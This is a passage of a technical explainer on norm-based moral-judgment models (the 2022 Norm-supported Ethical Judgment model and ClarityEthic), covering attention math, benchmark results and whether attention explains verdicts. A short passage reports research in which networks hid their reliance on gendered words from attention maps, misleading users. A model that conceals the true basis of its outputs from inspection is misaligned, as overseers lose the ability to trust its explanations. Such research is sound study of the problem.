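The integration module uses attention, a method for letting one vector draw information from a set of others. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the standard version. Each word in the sentence has a *query*, a vector that represents the kind of information to draw from the norms. Each norm has a *key* and a *value*. The module compares the word's query with each norm's key, and if they match, the word receives the information in that norm's value. Queries, keys and values are all learned transformations of the encoder's vectors.

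Let $q_i$ be the query for word *i*, $g_k$ the key for norm *k* and *n* the number of norms for the sentence. The share of attention that the word gives to the norm is

$$a_{ik} = \frac{e^{\,q_i \cdot g_k / \sqrt{d}}}{\sum_{l=1}^{n} e^{\,q_i \cdot g_l / \sqrt{d}}}$$

This is the softmax function again, so each word's shares add up to 1. The dot product $q_i \cdot g_k$ multiplies the two vectors position by position and adds up the results. It is large when the vectors point in similar directions. Vaswani and colleagues divide it by $\sqrt{d}$, where *d* is the number of entries in each vector, because dot products of long vectors tend to be large. Large inputs push the softmax towards giving one item nearly all the weight, and the model then learns very slowly.

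Ordinary attention has a drawback for this task. Because the shares must add up to 1, a word has to draw on something even if every norm is useless. Shen and colleagues therefore scale the contribution of each norm by its relevance score. Simplified to a single vector for each norm, the new vector for word *i* is

$$h_i' = \text{LayerNorm}\left(h_i + \sum_{k=1}^{n} r_k \, a_{ik} \, x_k\right)$$

where $h_i$ is the word's original vector and $x_k$ is the value of norm *k*. The sum is what the word receives from the norms. Adding it to $h_i$ means that the word keeps its original information, and LayerNorm rescales the numbers so that they stay in a steady range. If all the relevance scores are close to zero, the sum nearly vanishes and the network is left with little more than the sentence.

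Real attention layers usually run several such calculations, called heads, side by side. Vaswani and colleagues used eight. Different heads can learn different connections, so one might link a punch to injury while another links a friend to betrayal.

### A worked example

This example and its numbers are invented. For the sentence "I punched my friend because he stole from me", the generator has returned four norms. Three are relevant. The fourth, about visiting friends, was included because the sentence mentions a friend. The table shows how much of each norm reaches the words "punched" and "friend", before and after scaling by relevance.

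| Norm | Relevance | "punched": attention | "punched": after scaling | "friend": attention | "friend": after scaling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It is bad to injure a person | 0.9 | 0.534 | 0.481 | 0.083 | 0.074 |
| It is bad to steal from others | 0.8 | 0.197 | 0.157 | 0.224 | 0.180 |
| It is OK to want to take revenge | 0.6 | 0.197 | 0.118 | 0.083 | 0.050 |
| It is good to visit your friends | 0.1 | 0.072 | 0.007 | 0.610 | 0.061 |

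For "punched", the irrelevant norm about visiting receives only 0.072 of the attention. Scaling reduces this to 0.007, about 1% of everything the word receives. For "friend", the same norm receives 61% of the attention, but after scaling it contributes 0.061 out of a total of 0.365, or about 17%. The theft norm, which started with only 0.224, now contributes the most to "friend".

The relevance scores can change the vectors substantially. Suppose each value has just two numbers: (1, 0) for injury, (0, 1) for theft, (−0.5, 0.5) for revenge and (0, −1) for visiting. Without the scores, the word "friend" would receive about (0.04, −0.34) from the norms. With them, it receives about (0.05, 0.14). The second number changes from negative to positive because the scores reduce the influence of the irrelevant norm about visiting.

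Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, few of which have a meaning that a person could name. The example also assumes that the alignment module gave the bad norm a low relevance. With a relevance of 0.9, the norm would have kept most of its influence on "friend".

### Selective judgement: from words to a verdict

After integration, the network still has one vector for every word, and most of the words in a long story have little to do with who was wrong. The selective judgement module decides how much each one should count. In simplified form, it calculates

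$$b_i = \frac{e^{\,c \cdot h_i'}}{\sum_j e^{\,c \cdot h_j'}}, \qquad z = \sum_i b_i h_i', \qquad p = \text{softmax}(U z)$$

The learned vector *c* gives each word a raw score, and softmax turns the scores into weights $b_i$ that add up to 1. The weighted average *z* represents the story. The learned table *U* turns *z* into a raw score for each possible answer, and softmax converts these scores into the probabilities *p*.

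This method, attentive pooling, replaces the plain average that the alignment module uses. In a 400-token story, a plain average would give "punched" a weight of 0.0025, the same as "the". Attentive pooling can give "punched" a hundred times that weight. Liu and colleagues' module for selecting the important parts of a text does the same calculation.

One weighted average may still be too crude for a dispute between two people. *A Structured Self-attentive Sentence Embedding* (2017) applies several sets of weights to the same sentence, so that each can pick out a different aspect. Shen and colleagues apply this idea to blame, using one weighted average for the narrator and another for the other party. In the example, the narrator's average could give most weight to "punched" and the other party's to "stole".

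### Fitting the output to the forum's labels

The two poolings suit the labels in Scruples because four of the five labels depend only on whether the narrator did wrong and whether the other party did. "Everybody wrong", for example, means that both did. "More information needed" doesn't fit this scheme, so it needs a separate output.

Suppose the network gives a 30% probability that the narrator did wrong and an 80% probability that the other party did. If the two answers are independent, the probabilities are 6% for "author wrong", 56% for "other wrong", 24% for "everybody wrong" and 14% for "nobody wrong". A 5% probability for "more information needed" would reduce each of these by a twentieth. This is only one way of combining the answers. Separate outputs can help with rare labels such as "everybody wrong", because the network can also learn about the narrator's blame from "author wrong"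 stories and about the other party's from "other wrong" ones.

But forum members usually blame only one side. Excluding votes for more information, members blame the narrator in about 35% of votes and the other party in about 60%, with "everybody wrong" counted in both figures. If the two kinds of blame were unrelated across all votes, members would blame both sides in 21% of them, but they do so in only 5%. The network therefore has to learn that a story which makes one person look worse usually makes the other look better.

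"More information needed" is probably the hardest output to train. It is the rarest label, and in a hand-checked sample, the rules that Lourie and colleagues used to extract votes from comments found only 78% of its votes, compared with 91% or more for "author wrong", "other wrong" and "everybody wrong".

For the paired actions in Scruples, the model instead outputs a single score for each action. A softmax over the two scores gives the probability that people will pick the first as less ethical.

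### Training the modules

The model is trained mainly to predict the verdict, with cross-entropy as the loss. But Scruples has only 27,766 training stories, and a verdict doesn't show which of a story's norms were relevant. The alignment module could learn this only indirectly, as training adjusts its scores to improve the predicted verdicts.

Shen and colleagues therefore use auxiliary objectives, which are extra tasks that a network learns alongside its main one. One of these teaches relevance from natural language inference. Reimers and Gurevych used two collections for this kind of training, with 570,000 and 430,000 sentence pairs, so there is far more data for it than for the verdicts. For alignment, entailment and contradiction both count as relevant (*t* = 1), while neutral counts as irrelevant (*t* = 0). The usual loss for a yes-or-no target is

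$$L_{\text{rel}} = -\,t \log r - (1 - t)\log(1 - r)$$

where *r* is the module's relevance score. If a pair is relevant and the module scores it 0.9, the loss is about 0.11. If the module scores it 0.1, the loss is about 2.30.

The alignment module treats a norm as relevant even when the sentence contradicts the action in the norm. For example, "I kept the secret my friend told me" contradicts the action in a norm about revealing a friend's secrets. The norm is relevant because the contradiction shows that the narrator followed it. If alignment discarded contradictions, it would pass the judging network the norms that people broke but drop many of the ones they followed. The module only has to find norms that concern the conduct in the sentence, and later stages can determine whether the narrator followed them.

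The neutral label fits less well. In natural language inference, "neutral" means that the first sentence neither establishes nor rules out the second, but the two can still be closely related. "I punched my friend" is neutral towards "I wanted revenge", because people punch their friends for other reasons too. Training on this pair would teach the module to give the revenge norm a low score, although that norm is part of the narrator's defence. The verdict objective can correct some of these mistakes, but only if revenge matters in enough of the training stories.

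The part of the network that makes the judgment could also be trained on the rated actions in Social Chemistry 101. A verdict on a whole story is a much less direct training signal for whether betraying a friend is bad.

None of this training improves the norm generator. The generator samples its words, and the usual training method cannot pass a correction back through that random choice. If the generator misses the theft and the verdict is wrong, the judging network can learn to rely less on the norms it receives, but the generator will keep missing thefts.

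### Why the norms are not votes

Adding up the norms for and against the narrator, which is not how the model works, can give a misleading result because some norms judge another person's action. In the worked example, suppose "bad" counts as −1, "OK" as 0 and "good" as 1, and each rating is multiplied by the norm's relevance. The total is −0.9 − 0.8 + 0 + 0.1, or −1.6, which appears to be a clear verdict against the narrator. But the friend committed the theft, so the −0.8 should be +0.8, which brings the total to zero.

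Shen and colleagues' network uses the norms to change the vectors for the words, and a learned classifier then takes the changed vectors as input, without calculating such a total. The classifier can learn things that simple counting would get wrong: that the theft norm counts against whoever did the stealing, that the revenge norm matters more after a betrayal than after an argument about parking, and that three norms about a minor rudeness do not outweigh one about violence.

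This flexibility makes the verdicts harder to explain. A person can see that the injury norm has a relevance score of 0.9, but that score only controls how much of the norm enters the calculation. It doesn't show whether the norm moved the verdict towards or away from the narrator, or whether it had any effect at all. *Explainable Ethical Assessment on Human Behaviors by Generating Conflicting Social Norms* (2025) describes a later system that infers norms from opposing perspectives, so each norm belongs to one side.

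The design makes an erasure test easy to run. Setting one norm's relevance score to zero removes only that norm's contribution in the integration step, and the resulting change in the verdict measures how much the norm mattered. Setting all the scores to zero would show what the network would decide from the story alone.

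## Test results of the Norm-supported Ethical Judgment model

In 2022, the Norm-supported Ethical Judgment model achieved the best published scores on both parts of Scruples. The version with the large RoBERTa encoder reached a test macro-F1 of 37.32 on the anecdotes, compared with 30.5 for the best earlier model. It reached 78.59 on the paired actions, compared with 78.3. Shen and colleagues describe the gain on the anecdotes as 5.1 points, but the scores in their table are 6.8 points apart.

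The result on the pairs is close to a tie. The gap of 0.29 points amounts to about seven of the 2,360 test pairs, and a different random selection of pairs could easily move the score by more. Shen and colleagues suggest that little room for improvement remained, since people score 80.4, but a perfect predictor would score an estimated 84.6, which suggests there was somewhat more.

The gain on the anecdotes is too large to dismiss in this way, but much of it may come from a change unrelated to norms.

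### How much of the gain comes from the norms

Training on all the votes raises the score by itself, as Lourie and colleagues had found on the development data. They reported no test score for a model trained this way, so the 30.5 in the headline comparison comes from a model trained on majority labels. For a fairer comparison, Shen and colleagues trained several versions of the smaller RoBERTa base. The table gives each version's test macro-F1.

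| Version of RoBERTa base | Anecdotes | Pairs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text only, majority labels | 29.59 | 72.41 |
| Text only, Dirichlet layer | 30.97 | 73.80 |
| Text only, soft labels | 33.91 | 73.47 |
| Text with all norms pasted in | Too long to run | 73.43 |
| Text with filtered norms pasted in | Too long to run | 74.24 |
| Full norm-supported model | 35.07 | 74.95 |

On the anecdotes, soft labels alone add 4.3 points, and the full model scores another 1.2 points higher. This suggests that about four-fifths of the improvement comes from the labels and one-fifth from the norms.

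The 1.2-point difference doesn't fully isolate the effect of the norm modules. The main loss Shen and colleagues give for their model uses one correct label per story. If they trained on the anecdotes that way, the norm modules contributed more than 1.2 points, because they also made up for the missing soft labels. But the full model also has an extra network layer and separate outputs for the narrator's blame and the other party's, and either could improve the results without any norms.

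The same comparison is missing for the large encoder. With soft labels, the small RoBERTa scored 37.81 on the development stories, higher than the 34.6 that Lourie and colleagues got from the large one. Shen and colleagues evidently had a better way of training with soft labels, but they report no large model trained that way without norms. Such a model might have come fairly close to 37.32.

The pairs allow a better test of the norms themselves, because two short actions and their norms fit within RoBERTa's limit of about 512 tokens, which the anecdotes would far exceed. Adding all the norms to the input raised the score by 1.0 point over the text alone. The researchers then removed every norm to which a natural language inference model assigned more than a 20% probability of being neutral towards the text, and the gain grew to 1.8 points. The encoder is the same in all three cases, so the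 content of the norms probably accounts for most of this gain. Irrelevant norms also seem to lower the score, since the unfiltered version scored slightly below the Dirichlet layer, which uses no norms.

The special modules improve on the filtered norms by only 0.7 points on the pairs. Their main advantage is that they can handle long stories, where pasting isn't possible.

Many of these differences are small enough that they could be partly due to chance. Shen and colleagues ran each model from three random starting points and reported the test score that went with the best development score, but not how much the scores varied between runs. They released their code, but nobody appears to have published an independent replication.

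### Removing the modules

Shen and colleagues also removed parts of the model and measured how this affected its score on the development pairs. They label the full model in this test as large, but its score of 75.59 matches the base model's score elsewhere in their results.

| Change to the model | Macro-F1 | Loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 75.59 | |
| Use the inference model's relevance scores instead of the alignment module's | 75.15 | 0.44 |
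| Remove the auxiliary training objectives | 74.61 | 0.98 |
| Remove alignment | 74.54 | 1.05 |
| Remove integration | 73.57 | 2.02 |
| Remove all modules | 72.80 | 2.79 |

Removing integration lowers the score more than any other single change. This is expected if the norms are useful, because without integration they never reach the vectors for the text. The model without integration still scores 0.77 points above plain RoBERTa. It keeps its selective judgement module and still learns from the generator's ratings of actions through an auxiliary objective.

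Removing alignment lowers accuracy by about a percentage point, but using the natural language inference model's relevance scores directly recovers more than half of that loss. The learned scores add another 0.44 points, or about ten of the 2,340 development pairs. Their correlation with the inference model's scores is only 0.565, so training on verdicts changed how the module scores relevance.

Removing integration takes away a layer of the network as well as the norms, so some of the 2.02-point difference may come from the smaller network. Giving the full model the norms written for an unrelated pair would separate the two effects, but the tests lack this control. All the removals were tested on the pairs, whose situations average ten tokens, so they are weak evidence of which modules matter in a long story, where finding the relevant events is much harder.

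### Contested pairs

Shen and colleagues wanted norms to help most with dilemmas, so they split the development pairs into easy ones, where more than 80% of workers agreed, and hard ones. Five workers voted on each pair, so only unanimous pairs count as easy, and even a pair with a four-to-one vote counts as hard.

Compared with RoBERTa base plus a Dirichlet layer, the norm-supported model gained 2.1 points on the hard pairs (from 66.1 to 68.15) and 0.9 on the easy ones (from 89.2 to 90.05). The researchers take this as confirmation that the model handles dilemmas better. But the baseline made far more errors on the hard pairs. If these scores are treated as rough accuracies, the norm-supported model removed about 6% of the errors on the hard pairs and 8% on the easy ones, so by that measure norms helped no more on the hard pairs than on the easy ones.

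The hard pairs are also a poor substitute for the punching story, where several norms apply to the same events. The actions in each pair were matched at random, so workers may disagree just because both are about equally bad. No published result for this model shows whether the norm step helps when norms conflict within one story, since the researchers did not split the anecdotes by agreement.

The norms did not make the model noticeably better at predicting how people would divide, although it picked the majority's answer slightly more often on divided pairs. On the test pairs, the large model's cross-entropy was 0.5652, against 0.566 for the large RoBERTa with a Dirichlet layer. Lourie and colleagues estimate that a perfect predictor would reach 0.498. Shen and colleagues say they were trying to match the majority, not to model disagreement.

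### Incomplete stories and other errors

The model never correctly identified a test anecdote as "more information needed", so its precision and recall for that label were both zero. Since the label counts for a fifth of the macro-F1, the F1 scores for the other four labels must have averaged about 46.7 to produce the overall score of 37.32.

The large model had scored 41.20 on the development stories. Shen and colleagues found that leaving this label out closes most of the gap, and they attribute the failure to a difference between the development and test stories. However, the label is so rare that a few correct guesses on the development data could have had the same effect.

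The model gave a verdict about blame on every test story where most voters wanted to know more. To predict their label, a model has to detect what a story leaves out, such as whether a friend took money or only borrowed it. The generator writes norms about what a sentence mentions, so the norm step seems unlikely to help.

Shen and colleagues also examined 20 test anecdotes that the model had judged wrongly, and found that people had difficulty judging such stories even when shown the norms. This may partly excuse these errors, since the "correct" label can depend on one or two votes. It is also evidence that listing the norms doesn't resolve a dilemma. If people still can't decide after reading the list, the difficulty lies in weighing the norms or in working out what happened.

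Errors by the norm generator add to the problem. On test situations from Social Chemistry 101, it gave an action the same rating as the human annotators 71% of the time. Most mistakes were off by one step, such as "bad" for "very bad". In one story that the model got wrong, the researchers suspect the generator failed to handle a long sentence. They also list the amount of computation needed to encode so many norms as a limitation of the model.

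### Whether the attention weights explain the verdicts

There is less evidence for the norm-level explanations than for the model's accuracy. Shen and colleagues present two anecdotes alongside their generated norms, and shade the three norms that received the most attention. In the first anecdote, the norms fit the events and the shaded ones support the verdict. The second is the one with the long sentence, which the model misjudged. The researchers conclude that people can understand the norms and alignment scores, and that these explain the judgement intuitively. They did not ask users whether the norms helped them or test whether the shaded norms had produced the verdicts.

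Researchers have disputed since 2019 whether attention weights can explain a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019) argued in *Attention is not Explanation* that faithful weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, such as how much the output changes when the word is deleted. They also argued that different weights should produce a different output.

Their networks mostly failed both. On film reviews, attention had a rank correlation of about 0.37 with a gradient-based measure of how sensitive the output is to each word. A correlation of 1 would mean identical rankings. In one negative review, most of the attention fell on the word "waste". Jain and Wallace moved it to "was", leaving the rest of the network unchanged, and the prediction stayed almost exactly the same. A reader who saw only the second set of weights would have drawn a quite different conclusion about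 why the network classified the review as negative.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the first result but objected to the second because a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters and wouldn't have produced weights inserted by hand. They also argued that an explanation doesn't have to be the only possible one.

To make the test fairer, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained whole networks to give the same predictions as the originals with attention as different as possible. This was still possible, though the differences were less extreme. They then gave each set of weights to a simple network that processes every word without its neighbours. On the film reviews, the original weights led to an F1 of 90.5, equal weights to 86.3 and the adversarial weights to 70.0, so the original weights had captured something real about which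 words matter. But they concede that the alternatives should give pause to anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" in attention.

Both studies used recurrent networks, which process text in order, so neither is conclusive for a model like this one. Some features of its design favour attention as an explanation. Jain and Wallace found much better agreement (about 0.65 on the film reviews) in simpler networks that do not mix information between words before applying attention. The norm-supported model similarly encodes each norm separately, so a norm's vector contains nothing from the story or from other norms. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reviews research by Vashishth and colleagues showing that attention is more informative when a task involves two texts, as this one does with the sentence and the norm, than when it involves one.

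Other features weaken the case. After integration, another layer mixes the words of the story together, and the model can still reach its verdict from the story alone. On the development pairs, plain RoBERTa scored 72.80 without norms and the full model scored 75.59 with them, so the norms probably change the answer in only a minority of cases. The shading looks equally convincing whether or not the norms changed the answer.

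A high attention weight also doesn't show how a norm affected the judgement. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) analyses a simple attention-based classifier mathematically. The classifier's output depends on each attention weight multiplied by the contribution of the corresponding value, which can be positive, negative or close to zero. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an injury norm has a weight of 0.48 and a contribution of 0.1 towards blaming the narrator, while a theft norm has a weight of 0.16 and a contribution of −0.9. Their effects are 0.048 and −0.144, so the theft norm has three times the effect, in the opposite direction, with a third of the weight. Shading the norms by attention would wrongly make the injury norm look more important.

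Lopardo and colleagues conclude that methods which measure the effect of changing the input are more informative, though they note that these methods also have faults. In *The elephant in the interpretability room*, Bastings and Filippova (2020) asked why anyone wanting faithful importance scores would use attention when other methods exist for that purpose. One answer from Bibal and colleagues is that attention is already part of the model, so it would be convenient if it also served as an explanation.

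Attention can also mislead people about bias. Bibal and colleagues describe an experiment in which Pruthi and colleagues penalised networks for giving attention to gendered words. The networks kept using those words, but the attention maps no longer showed this, and users wrongly believed the models were unbiased. A moral judgement model could have the same problem without anyone intending it. It might learn the forum voters' gender bias but display only unobjectionable norms about loyalty and theft.

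A user study would at least show whether people find the shaded norms helpful. Akula and Zhu (2022) report discouraging results in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*. They concluded from experiments with people that attention was not a suitable way to increase trust in a model or reliance on it, even though they looked only at tasks where attention agreed well with other measures of importance. Norms written as sentences may be easier to use than highlighted words, but this needs separate testing.

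Faithfulness is harder to test because deletion tests have known problems. *Learning to Explain* (2026) points out that deleting words can leave text unlike the training data, and that a network may compensate through other pathways when it loses an important input. The first problem should be mild if researchers erase a norm by setting its relevance score to zero, since the network was trained with some norms scored close to zero. Compensation is more of a concern because several of the five norms for a sentence may express the same rule. Removing one norm about theft might change nothing if two others remain, so a fair test would have to remove all three together.

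## ClarityEthic, which states norms for and against an action

The relevance scores in the 2022 model don't show which side a norm favoured. *ClarityEthic* (Sun, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that takes a one-sentence action, writes one norm in favour of it and one against it, and gives a verdict of "support" or "oppose". The first version was released in December 2024, and a revised version, *Explainable Ethical Assessment on Human Behaviors by Generating Conflicting Social Norms*, was published in December 2025. The norms affect some of the verdicts in the first version but none in the revised version's main set-up.

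### Two paths for one action

ClarityEthic has three parts, each a separate fine-tuned copy of the language model T5-large. The *rationale generator* writes a short argument for or against the action, depending on whether its input begins with "Explain why to support the action" or "Explain why to oppose the action". The *norm generator* condenses the argument into a one-sentence norm. The *valence scorer* rates the action's valence, meaning how far the action deserves support or opposition.

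One test action is a woman staying silent about a crime. The table gives the result for each path, with the rationales shortened.

| | Support path | Oppose path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rationale | She is following the norm against snitching and avoids harm or distress to herself | Her silence may prolong a cycle of violence and let the offender carry on |
| Norm | It is bad to be a snitch | It is good to speak up against crimes |
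| Score | 0.955 | 0.995 |

The oppose path has the higher score, so the verdict is "oppose". The rationale comes before the norm because norms are brief and leave out the connection to the case. For example, the rationale includes the point that the woman may be protecting herself, which the norm "It is bad to be a snitch" leaves out.

### Moral Stories

ClarityEthic learned mainly from *Moral Stories* (Emelin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2020), a dataset of 12,000 seven-sentence stories. Crowd workers received three norms from Social Chemistry 101, chose one, and wrote a story in which a character could reach the same goal by following the norm or by breaking it. One story is about walking a dog.

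| Part | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Norm | People should keep their pets on a leash |
| Situation | James takes his energetic border collie on long walks |
| Intention | He wants to tire her out so that she is calm at home |
| Moral action | He walks her on the leash for an hour |
| Moral consequence | She flops down exhausted at home |
| Immoral action | He lets her run free while he walks |
| Immoral consequence | She jumps on a pedestrian, who threatens to call animal control |

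Emelin and colleagues left out controversial norms and told workers to avoid loaded words such as "steal" when describing the actions. The dataset therefore has few contested cases, if any, and tests whether a model can recognise when someone breaks a widely accepted norm.

They fine-tuned RoBERTa to label actions as moral or immoral and varied how much of the story they gave it. They divided the stories into training and test sets in three ways. The first put the most unusual norms in the test set, the second removed words that reveal the answer, and the third tested on pairs of actions with nearly identical wording.

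| Input | Unusual norms | No giveaway words | Similar wording |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Action only | 84% | 79% | 80% |
| Action and norm | 92% | 88% | 87% |
| Action, norm, situation and intention | 93% | 92% | 90% |
| All of these and the consequence | 99% | 99% | 99% |

The human-written norm adds seven to nine points. This is good evidence that a classifier can use a norm when given the right one, because both actions in a story share the norm and it can't reveal the label by itself. The jump to 99% occurs because workers tended to give good actions happy consequences and bad actions unhappy ones, so a classifier can succeed by detecting whether the story ends well.

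### Training small models on a large model's reasons

Moral Stories has norms but no rationales, so Sun and colleagues asked ChatGPT to write them. Their prompt contained a norm, an action that follows it and an action that breaks it. ChatGPT had to consider how the two actions were related and then justify a judgement of each. The small rationale generator learned to reproduce these rationales from the action alone, so ClarityEthic no longer needed ChatGPT after training.

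The small model has a harder task than ChatGPT, which had the norm and both actions to compare. The small model may also have learned ChatGPT's mistakes. To limit this, the researchers trained the norm generator with ChatGPT's rationales as input and norms written by people as the target output. Three people also checked 50 rationales for offensive or biased content and found no evident bias, but they didn't assess the quality of the arguments.

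According to the training formulas in both versions, ClarityEthic's generator is trained only to support actions that people judged right and to oppose actions they judged wrong. When ClarityEthic judges a new action, however, it has to argue both for and against it. One of the two paths therefore always requires something the generator wasn't trained to do, such as defending bad conduct.

The first version includes an example of how this can go wrong. A student called Logan writes notes on his hand and looks at them during an exam. The supporting rationale is that he is taking responsibility for his own learning, but the norm generator turned this attempted defence into "It's bad to cheat on an exam". The opposing path ended with "It's wrong to cheat on an exam". Sun and colleagues consider this outcome reasonable, since the verdict is easier when the two paths agree. But a reader who sees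 no norm in favour of an action can't tell whether there is none or the generator failed to find it.

### How the triplet loss groups actions

After this first stage of training, the researchers fine-tuned the two generators with a *triplet loss*, which compares three actions at a time. The first follows a norm, as when Robert hires the most qualified candidate, who is overweight. The second breaks the same norm, as when Robert turns down a qualified applicant because of her weight. The third follows an unrelated norm, as when Jane shoos a bear away without hurting it.

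The system generates a norm for each action and converts the norms into vectors. Let $d(a, b)$ be the distance between the vectors for actions *a* and *b*. The loss is

$$L_{\text{trip}} = \max\bigl(0,\; d(a_s, a_o) - d(a_s, a'_s) + \alpha\bigr)$$

where $a_s$ is the hiring, $a_o$ is the refusal to hire and $a'_s$ is the scene with the bear. The margin α, usually about 0.3, sets how much closer the first pair must be than the second. Suppose that the norms for the two hiring decisions are 0.5 apart and the norms for the hiring and the bear are 0.6 apart. The loss is 0.5 − 0.6 + 0.3, or 0.2, so training moves the first two norms together and pushes the third away. If the distances were 0.4 and 0.9, the result would be negative, the loss would be zero and training would leave the vectors alone.

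This teaches the generators that hiring and refusing to hire raise the same issue, even though people judge them in opposite ways. The triplet loss raised the norms' BLEU score modestly, from 5.47 to 6.11 out of 100. For a man who calls the emergency services about a house fire, the generator trained without the triplet loss wrote that it is good to help your neighbours. The generator trained with it produced a more fitting norm about calling for help when someone is in danger.

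The loss doesn't teach the system about conflicts between norms. Every story in Moral Stories has one norm, with one action that follows it and one that breaks it. The norms against being a snitch and for speaking up against crimes support opposite judgements of the same act, and the training stories have no such pairs. The triplet loss may even discourage the system from generating conflicting norms, since it rewards similar norms for opposite judgements. Sun and colleagues partly attribute the matching norms in Logan's case to this loss.

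### Accuracy on Moral Stories and ETHICS

The second benchmark is ETHICS, which Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020. ClarityEthic uses three of its five parts: justice, deontology (duties and rules) and virtue. In a justice example, a cleaner can reasonably claim that she deserves wages for cleaning her boss's house every day, but not that she deserves a new car. In a deontology example, the task is to judge whether someone has a good excuse for not repaying their sister.

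The labels "support" and "oppose" are a bad fit for the virtue part, where the task is to decide whether a word describes somebody's behaviour. For a hiker who turns back when the trail gets steeper, "timidity" is correct and "honest" is incorrect. ClarityEthic treats the correct pairing as an action to support, although few people would call timidity a virtue.

The table gives the accuracies reported in the published version. ClarityCoT, a variant with no training of its own, prompts a general language model to write a norm and rationale for each side, decide which pair is more reasonable, and then give a verdict.

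| System | Moral Stories | ETHICS |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT | 0.725 | 0.700 |
| ClarityCoT with ChatGPT | 0.781 | 0.723 |
| GPT-4o | 0.752 | 0.701 |
| ClarityCoT with GPT-4o | 0.780 | 0.715 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 0.801 | 0.700 |
| T5-large, fine-tuned | 0.806 | 0.705 |
| Flan-T5-large, fine-tuned | 0.818 | 0.721 |
| ClarityEthic | 0.838 | 0.761 |

ClarityCoT is the better evidence that considering both sides helps, because the underlying model stays the same. It raised ChatGPT's accuracy on Moral Stories by 5.6 points and GPT-4o's by 2.8. But ClarityCoT prompts the model to reason step by step as well as to argue both sides, and either could account for the gain. It also did slightly better than MoralCoT (0.771), an earlier prompting method for judging when a norm may be broken.

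ClarityEthic's lead over the general models is less impressive than it appears. It trained on about 22,000 labelled actions from Moral Stories, while the general models saw none, so it may have done better partly because it had learned how these workers wrote. It is also no more accurate than the plain RoBERTa that Emelin and colleagues trained, which scored between 79% and 84% when given only the action, depending on how they divided the stories. In Sun and colleagues' tests, RoBERTa scored 0.802.

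It's also unclear whether the GPT-4o result came from GPT-4o or GPT-4, because the first version gives exactly the same accuracy and macro-F1 for GPT-4.

The Claude 3 and GPT-4o versions tested all date from 2024, and later models can do far better. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 scored 98.8% on 400 scenarios from Moral Stories. The Llama model in the same test scored 74.8%, and the Qwen model scored 49.9%, which is no better than guessing. These figures can't be compared directly with ClarityEthic's 0.838, because accuracy on this dataset depends heavily on how much of the story a model is given. Even so, GPT-5's score makes it unsafe to conclude that small specialised models beat general ones at this task.

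GPT-5 scored only 67.4% on ETHICS. On the virtue questions, every model in that study did worse than always giving the most common answer, which was right 88.3% of the time. The study's sample was unbalanced, whereas Sun and colleagues used equal numbers of actions to support and oppose, so the two sets of ETHICS scores aren't comparable either.

### Why the norms do not explain the verdict

In the published version, the valence scorer receives only the action, not the rationales and norms, which the generators write separately. ClarityEthic's verdict against the woman's silence was therefore not based on the norm that it is good to speak up against crimes, and it would have been the same if the norm generator had written something absurd or nothing at all.

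Sun and colleagues also tested the scorer with the generated text as input. The table gives its accuracy in each case, along with that of a scorer trained only on actions.

| Training | Input when judging | Moral Stories | ETHICS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Actions only | Action | 0.806 | 0.705 |
| Actions, norms and rationales | Action | 0.838 | 0.761 |
| Actions, norms and rationales | Action and generated norm | 0.827 | 0.659 |
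| Actions, norms and rationales | Action and generated rationale | 0.780 | 0.737 |

Training with both norms and rationales adds 3.2 points on Moral Stories and 5.6 on ETHICS. But giving the scorer generated norms or rationales when it judges an action makes it less accurate. The norms lower accuracy by 1.1 points on Moral Stories, or about 22 of the 2,000 test actions, and by 10.2 points on ETHICS.

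The researchers attribute this to the model overfitting to particular patterns of language and not fully understanding the moral context. They point to earlier studies in which writing out an explanation made language models less accurate at other tasks. Their account may be right, but it doesn't explain why human-written norms helped RoBERTa so much.

Part of the explanation may be that the scorer was trained on a different kind of norm from the kind it uses to judge new actions. The training norms were written by humans and are the same for both actions in a story, so they favour neither. For a new action, the scorer receives two norms written by the system, one supporting the action and one opposing it. If the scorer has learned to rely on its norms, the one written for the weaker side could easily mislead it. On ETHICS, the norms are only general definitions, such as "giving people what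 they are due", so they help little with particular cases.

The norms in the published version can be plausible explanations of the verdict, but they are not faithful ones, and an erasure test is hardly needed to show this. The arrangement is very close to the one Jacovi and Goldberg warned about.

Norms influenced the scorer's training, but that connection is weak and doesn't show that any particular norm led to any particular verdict. Because the system tries to write a norm for each side, it will usually have one that matches whichever verdict the scorer gives. The justifications for the 16% of Moral Stories actions it judges wrongly can therefore look as good as those for the actions it judges correctly.

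A more faithful variant takes the norms as input, so its verdicts can at least depend on them, and it is only 1.1 points less accurate on Moral Stories. For many uses that loss of accuracy would be acceptable, though someone would still need to swap the norms and check that the verdicts change.

Sun and colleagues' first version used norms for only some of its verdicts. The scorer first judged the action alone and kept that verdict if its confidence was above a threshold, set between 0.90 and 0.99. Otherwise it judged the action twice more, once with each generated norm, and kept the more confident result. This was meant to stop poor norms from spoiling good verdicts. This version scored 0.845 on Moral Stories, slightly higher than the published one, but the researchers didn't report how often the scorer used the norms. An explanation could therefore be faithful when the scorer's initial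 confidence was low but have no bearing on the verdict when it was high, and readers couldn't tell which was the case.

The scores for the woman who stayed silent are also confusing. If they came from the action alone, the probabilities of "support" and "oppose" should add up to 1, but 0.955 and 0.995 add up to 1.95. They probably come from separate runs with each side's text included, as in the less accurate variant, so the example would illustrate a different procedure from the one behind the headline accuracy. If 0.955 is the scorer's confidence in "support" when given the norm about snitching, then that norm was enough to reverse its classification, and the verdict depended on a difference of 0.04.

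### Changing the norm and changing the story

Fitzgerald (2024), in *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, ran something close to an erasure test on a Moral Stories classifier. Fitzgerald edited stories by hand to make a *contrast set*, a collection of test cases with small, deliberate changes, and used it to test a version of RoBERTa that took the norm, situation, intention, action and consequence as input. The model was 99.55% accurate on the original stories.

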